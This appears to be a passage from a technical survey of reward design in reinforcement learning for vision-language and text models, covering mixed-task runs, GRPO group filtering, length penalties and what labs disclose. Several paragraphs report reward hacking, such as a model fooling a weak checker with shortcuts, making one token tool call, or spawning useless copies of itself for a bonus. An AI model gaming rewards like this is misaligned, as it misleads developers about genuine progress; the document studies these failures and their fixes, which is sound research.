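All tasks in a mixed run update the same model, so a bad reward for one task can damage the others. Z.ai saw this in a run with a carefully tuned checker for science and mathematics but poor checkers for two groups of miscellaneous image questions. On questions about single images, the reward rose but accuracy did not improve. On questions about several images, the model learned shortcuts that repeatedly fooled the checker. After step 150, the science and mathematics reward stopped rising, and scores on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D fell sharply.

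Z.ai concludes that any weak checker can make the whole run fail. A matching run with only the faulty checkers repaired would strengthen the evidence, but the timing and breadth of the decline make the explanation plausible.

*GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) reports that, for its successor model, Z.ai labels every training example with its source and tracks rewards separately for each source. This helps developers locate problems, but reward hacking also raises the tracked reward and so looks like progress, which is why they also need separate tests of accuracy.

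That model trained on more than 30 categories of task together. It scored 7.7 percent higher than the supervised version on CharXiv, a chart test, and 1.8 percent higher on a group of academic and mathematics tests. Skills left out of reinforcement learning sometimes declined, although Z.ai's earlier report had found that such skills held up quite well. Developers therefore have to test whether these skills have declined.

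Combined rewards can also miss behavior that none of them measures. The Qwen team trained a model to use image tools over several turns, with one reward for the final answer and another for coherent reasoning. In early experiments, the model learned to make a single tool call whatever the task required. The team then added a reward for matching a target number of calls, which another model estimated from the task's difficulty. A model could still meet the target with useless calls, much as models rewarded for cropping images could use irrelevant crops.

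Moonshot had a related problem when training a model to delegate work to copies of itself. It rewarded the model for starting copies, but the model could earn this reward by starting many of them without dividing the work sensibly. Moonshot added a reward for subtasks that the copies finished, then gradually reduced the weight of both extra rewards to zero, leaving only the reward for the overall result.

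### What a judge cost a text model

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of different rewards on a model for English and eight Indian languages. The model doesn't take images, so the results only show how rewards affect text.

An unreleased version of the model, trained against a judge that compared pairs of responses, gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark. But when asked to translate into English, it used the right script only 24.5 percent of the time, down from 98.6 percent, and often copied the original text instead. The reward's term for consistent script evidently didn't prevent this. On questions that called for a short quotation from a passage, scores fell by 24 to 38 points, largely because the model put the right words inside a full sentence.

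Training with program-checked rewards can also make a model answer in the wrong language. In the released version, trained without a judge, the share of Indian-language quotation questions answered in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 percent. No reward depended on the language, and English responses earned slightly higher rewards on average. The language penalties in STEP3-VL, Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.5V are meant to prevent this kind of failure.

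The judge couldn't see the model's reasoning, so Raj and colleagues added a reward to control its length. A bonus for the shortest reasoning cut the average length from 6,020 characters to zero, even as the judge's score improved. Rewarding a target length instead still shortened the reasoning by 60 percent and lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The researchers finally penalised only reasoning that exceeded a generous limit.

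Moonshot's method, Toggle, also sets an upper limit on response length, but applies it only in alternating phases of training. In those phases, a response over the limit gets no reward if the model already solves that problem often enough. In the other phases, responses can use the full length. In tests on an earlier text model, Toggle shortened output by 25 to 30 percent with little effect on performance.

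Raj and colleagues recovered 81 percent of the performance lost on six benchmarks by training the model to match the word probabilities it had produced before training with the judge. The model kept much of its gain from the judge, but some skills that hadn't declined got slightly worse.

### Why the planned mixture changes

In another run, Raj and colleagues planned for the judge to score 70 percent of prompts and for a program that marked answers right or wrong to score the other 30 percent. The program often gave all 16 responses to a prompt the same reward. Such groups give GRPO no training signal, so the training system discarded them and drew new prompts. The judge had to rank one response above the other in every comparison, and the system discarded none of its groups.

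If source k supplies a share w_k of the prompts, and a fraction z_k of its groups have uniform rewards, its share of the groups that remain is

$$\frac{w_k(1-z_k)}{\sum_j w_j(1-z_j)}$$

Between 35 and 49 percent of the program-checked groups were discarded. The judge's share therefore rose from 70 percent to between 78 and 82 percent, consistent with the reported ratio of roughly 80 to 20. Keeping the discarded groups, whose rewards were uniform, would not have restored the planned 70 percent, because their advantages are all zero.

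The run often had to generate a second batch of responses, which made each step 2.27 times slower than with the judge alone. Raj and colleagues stopped the run after 30 steps, so it shows how the mixture changed and how much the filtering slowed training, but not how well an 80:20 mixture would have worked in a full run.

The same shift can happen among visual tasks. Suppose half the prompts ask the model to count objects and earn a reward of 1 or 0, while the other half ask for bounding boxes and are rewarded by the amount of overlap. Overlaps are rarely identical, so nearly all the box groups remain useful. Once the policy counts correctly 95 percent of the time, about 44 percent of groups of 16 counting answers are entirely correct. Counting then makes up only 36 percent of the useful groups, although the developer hasn't changed the settings.

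This can happen early in training. In a Z.ai pilot run, the model was answering over half of the prompts with more than 90 percent accuracy after 200 steps. Z.ai compensates by generating extra groups. If the fraction with uniform rewards was z in the previous step, it multiplies the number by a smoothed version of

$$\frac{1}{1-z}$$

At z = 0.4, this means about 1.67 times as many groups. Z.ai then keeps the groups split most evenly between right and wrong answers. This keeps the batch the right size but can shift the mixture further towards subjects of moderate difficulty.

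A developer can compensate for discarded groups by including more program-checked prompts from the start. With 42 percent of the program-checked groups discarded, these prompts would have to make up about 42 percent of all prompts to supply 30 percent of the surviving groups. StepFun and the Qwen team remove questions that are too easy or too hard before training, which avoids most of the wasted generation, but the right selection changes as the policy improves.

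Groups that are kept because a judge gave slightly different scores may contain little information. In a related run, Raj and colleagues set a minimum of 0.05 for the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In the earlier example, where a judge gave four bad answers 0.05 and four others 0, this would reduce the advantages from ±1 to about ±0.5.

### What developers disclose

These reports name the checks and judges but omit much of what another developer would need to reproduce the mixture. The Qwen team used about 30,000 prompts for its reasoning stage and fixed the proportion of each task in every batch, but doesn't list the proportions. Z.ai also set its proportions through pilot runs. Neither report compares alternative mixtures in a controlled experiment. Developers also order the stages differently, and there is no direct test of which order works better.

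OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally disclose less about the rewards behind their leading models. Their system cards and model cards describe training in broad terms and concentrate on capabilities and safety tests. They usually omit the reward formulas, the proportion of each task and the rules for discarding prompts. Moonshot compares Kimi K2.5 with these companies' models on dozens of benchmarks, but the scores can't show whether a difference comes from the rewards, the pretraining data or the size of the model.
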